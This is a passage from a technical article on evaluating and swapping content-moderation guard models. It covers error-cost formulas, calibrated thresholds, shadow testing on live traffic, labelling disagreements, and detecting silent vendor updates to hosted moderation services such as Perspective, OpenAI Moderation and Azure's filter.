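4 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.08

so the same score now means about a 7.5% chance of harm. This affects real services. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic text, which few platforms resemble.

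### Which errors can the product afford?

Hu compares models with a version of the cost formula that sets the cost of a false alarm to 1:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

R is the average loss per input, π is the share of inputs that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The next table gives R for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 2, using their rates from Hu's test, and for a program that never flags anything.

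| Traffic and costs | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 2 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 0.067 | 0.262 | 0.050 |
| 25% harmful, λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.50 |

GPT-4.1 mini's errors do less total harm in the first row because nearly all the traffic is harmless and the model raises few false alarms. Gemma's errors do less in the second because misses account for most of the harm. For Gemma to become the better choice, a miss has to be about 23 times as bad as a false alarm when 5% of traffic is harmful, and 3.7 times as bad when 25% is.

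Hu's comparison leaves out the useful check in the last column. When misses and false alarms are weighted equally and 5% of traffic is harmful, using no guard gives a lower weighted error than using either model. Hu also finds that OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the open models when 1% of the content is harmful, but flagging nothing would give a lower one at all three values of λ that Hu tried (1, 5 and 10). An operator who wants a guard in traffic like that must believe that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and should specify how many times worse.

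Once the scores are well calibrated, that number also gives the threshold. If *p* is the chance that a text is harmful, flagging it costs 1 − *p* on average and passing it costs λ × *p*. Flagging is cheaper whenever

*p* > 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the threshold is about 0.09, so an operator who kept a default of 0.5 would pass many texts worth flagging.

### A test on the product's own traffic

Published error rates can help an operator choose candidates, but WildGuard's very different false-alarm rates on XSTest and OR-Bench show that they may be a poor guide to how a guard will perform in a particular product. The operator can run the new guard in the background on the same inputs as the old one, only recording its verdicts while the old guard keeps making the decisions. Running some inputs several times would show how many of the changed verdicts are just jitter of the kind Weng and colleagues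 measured.

Ordinary traffic may contain too few examples of rare harms, so the operator should add some known cases. The operator should also add cases that test for technical faults. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. A long harmless message with a threat at the end would have exposed that limit.

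Another simple test is to have the guard judge a blank response. Liu and colleagues paired blank responses with harmful and harmless prompts and asked Llama Guard 3 to judge only the response. Its average probability of "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts but 16% after harmful ones, so it was partly judging the prompt. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a related check that uses a guard's confidence on meaningless input to detect a built-in preference for "safe" or "unsafe".

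The next step is to list every changed verdict by harm category, language and the group that the text mentions. Totals can hide large changes in all three. For example, ShieldGemma flags almost no fraud, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" setting has a greater effect outside English, and the hosted services have different biases towards different groups.

People then need to label a sample of the changed verdicts. They don't have to label the rest of the traffic to find out which guard is cheaper, because an input on which the guards agree costs the same with either one. Suppose the guards disagree on 3,000 of 100,000 inputs, and reviewers label 300 from each side:

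| | Only the old guard flags | Only the new guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Harmful in the sample of 300 | 60 | 45 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 240 | 270 |
| Estimated harmless in total | 960 | 1,530 |

The swap would add 1,530 false alarms and remove 960. It would add 240 misses and remove 270. The total cost would therefore change by

(1,530 − 960) + λ × (240 − 270) = 570 − 30λ

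which favours the new guard if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But the estimate of 30 extra catches has a margin of error of about 80, so the new guard might actually catch less harm than the old one. Labelling all 3,000 inputs would remove this sampling error and take about 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

The reviewers should apply the product's own policy without seeing which guard flagged a text. Language models are a risky substitute for human reviewers. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items to check the benchmark labels. On the 25 items from Aegis, the two models had a kappa of 0.91 with each other but only 0.68 and 0.61 with the existing labels. The models may have been right, but their agreement doesn't show that they were. Reviewers also need a random sample of the inputs that both guards pass, to find violations that both missed.

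The operator should set a separate threshold for the new guard before the final comparison. Two scales can differ even if both run from 0 to 1, as the conversion of Azure's severities showed. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues found that moderation models performed inconsistently when the required strictness changed, so a threshold that suits one policy may not suit the next. Labels on the changed verdicts aren't enough to choose a threshold, since moving it will change other verdicts. The operator also needs labels for inputs on both sides of each threshold under consideration, and some labels held back to check the final choice.

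All of this is easier if the application stores the guard's raw output and scores along with `valid`. The operator can then use the scores to calculate verdicts at a new threshold without rerunning the guard, and use the raw output to trace parsing failures and recount Qwen3Guard's "controversial" results. The record should also include the version of the guard, the wrapper, the policy and the threshold, because a change to any of them can change the verdict.

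### When the guard changes by itself

A hosted guard can change even if the operator never swaps it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns that policies based on category scores "may need recalibration over time". Mozilla.ai's wrapper page, *OpenAI Moderation*, lists `omni-moderation-latest` as the default model, a name that can point to a newer model after an upgrade. The page calls the scores calibrated, but even if they are now, they may not stay calibrated for a particular product.

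OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* also refers to the model by a dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and reports that the update improved accuracy across forty languages. This improvement means that the verdicts on some texts changed. Logging the model's name may not reveal such a change, because the sample response in OpenAI's guide gives the name only as `omni-moderation-latest`.

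Mistral puts a version number in the name of each moderation model and deprecated `mistral-moderation-2411` on 31 March 2026. The replacement has updated categories for dangerous content, crime and jailbreaking, and customers have to change their settings to use it. The threshold that Fasching and Lelkes inferred for Mistral's service in 2025 predates the replacement, so it may no longer apply.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers two tiers. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says the older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier covers many more languages. It suggests customers might stay on Classic if they haven't retested the thresholds they use to check answers against source documents. It recommends that customers who do move start with less critical workloads, which would be sensible for any swap.

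Customers of Microsoft's filter may have less warning. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described a prompt that asked a model to turn an incident report into structured data. In July, the filter flagged the prompt for self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later it passed consistently, although Donoher hadn't changed the prompt or the filter settings. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that there was no public changelog for the filter. This is one developer's report, and Microsoft didn't confirm an update, but without a changelog Donoher had no way to check whether there had been one.

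The evidence from Perspective is much stronger. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) did the rescoring that nearly halved the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They also rescored the stored outputs of models in HELM, a benchmark then about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity, although its outputs hadn't changed. Jigsaw had said it couldn't announce every update.

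Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and keeping a control set, a fixed collection of texts to score again at intervals. An operator could do the same with 1,000 stored inputs, including many with scores near the threshold, where a small change in the model is most likely to change a verdict. If about 10 verdicts normally differ between runs and 60 differ this week, the vendor has probably changed something. The operator can then compare the new verdicts with the stored ones, as in a planned swap.

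Perspective's remaining users can run it beside a possible replacement until the service closes on 31 December 2026. After that, they will have only the scores they saved and those that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million texts.
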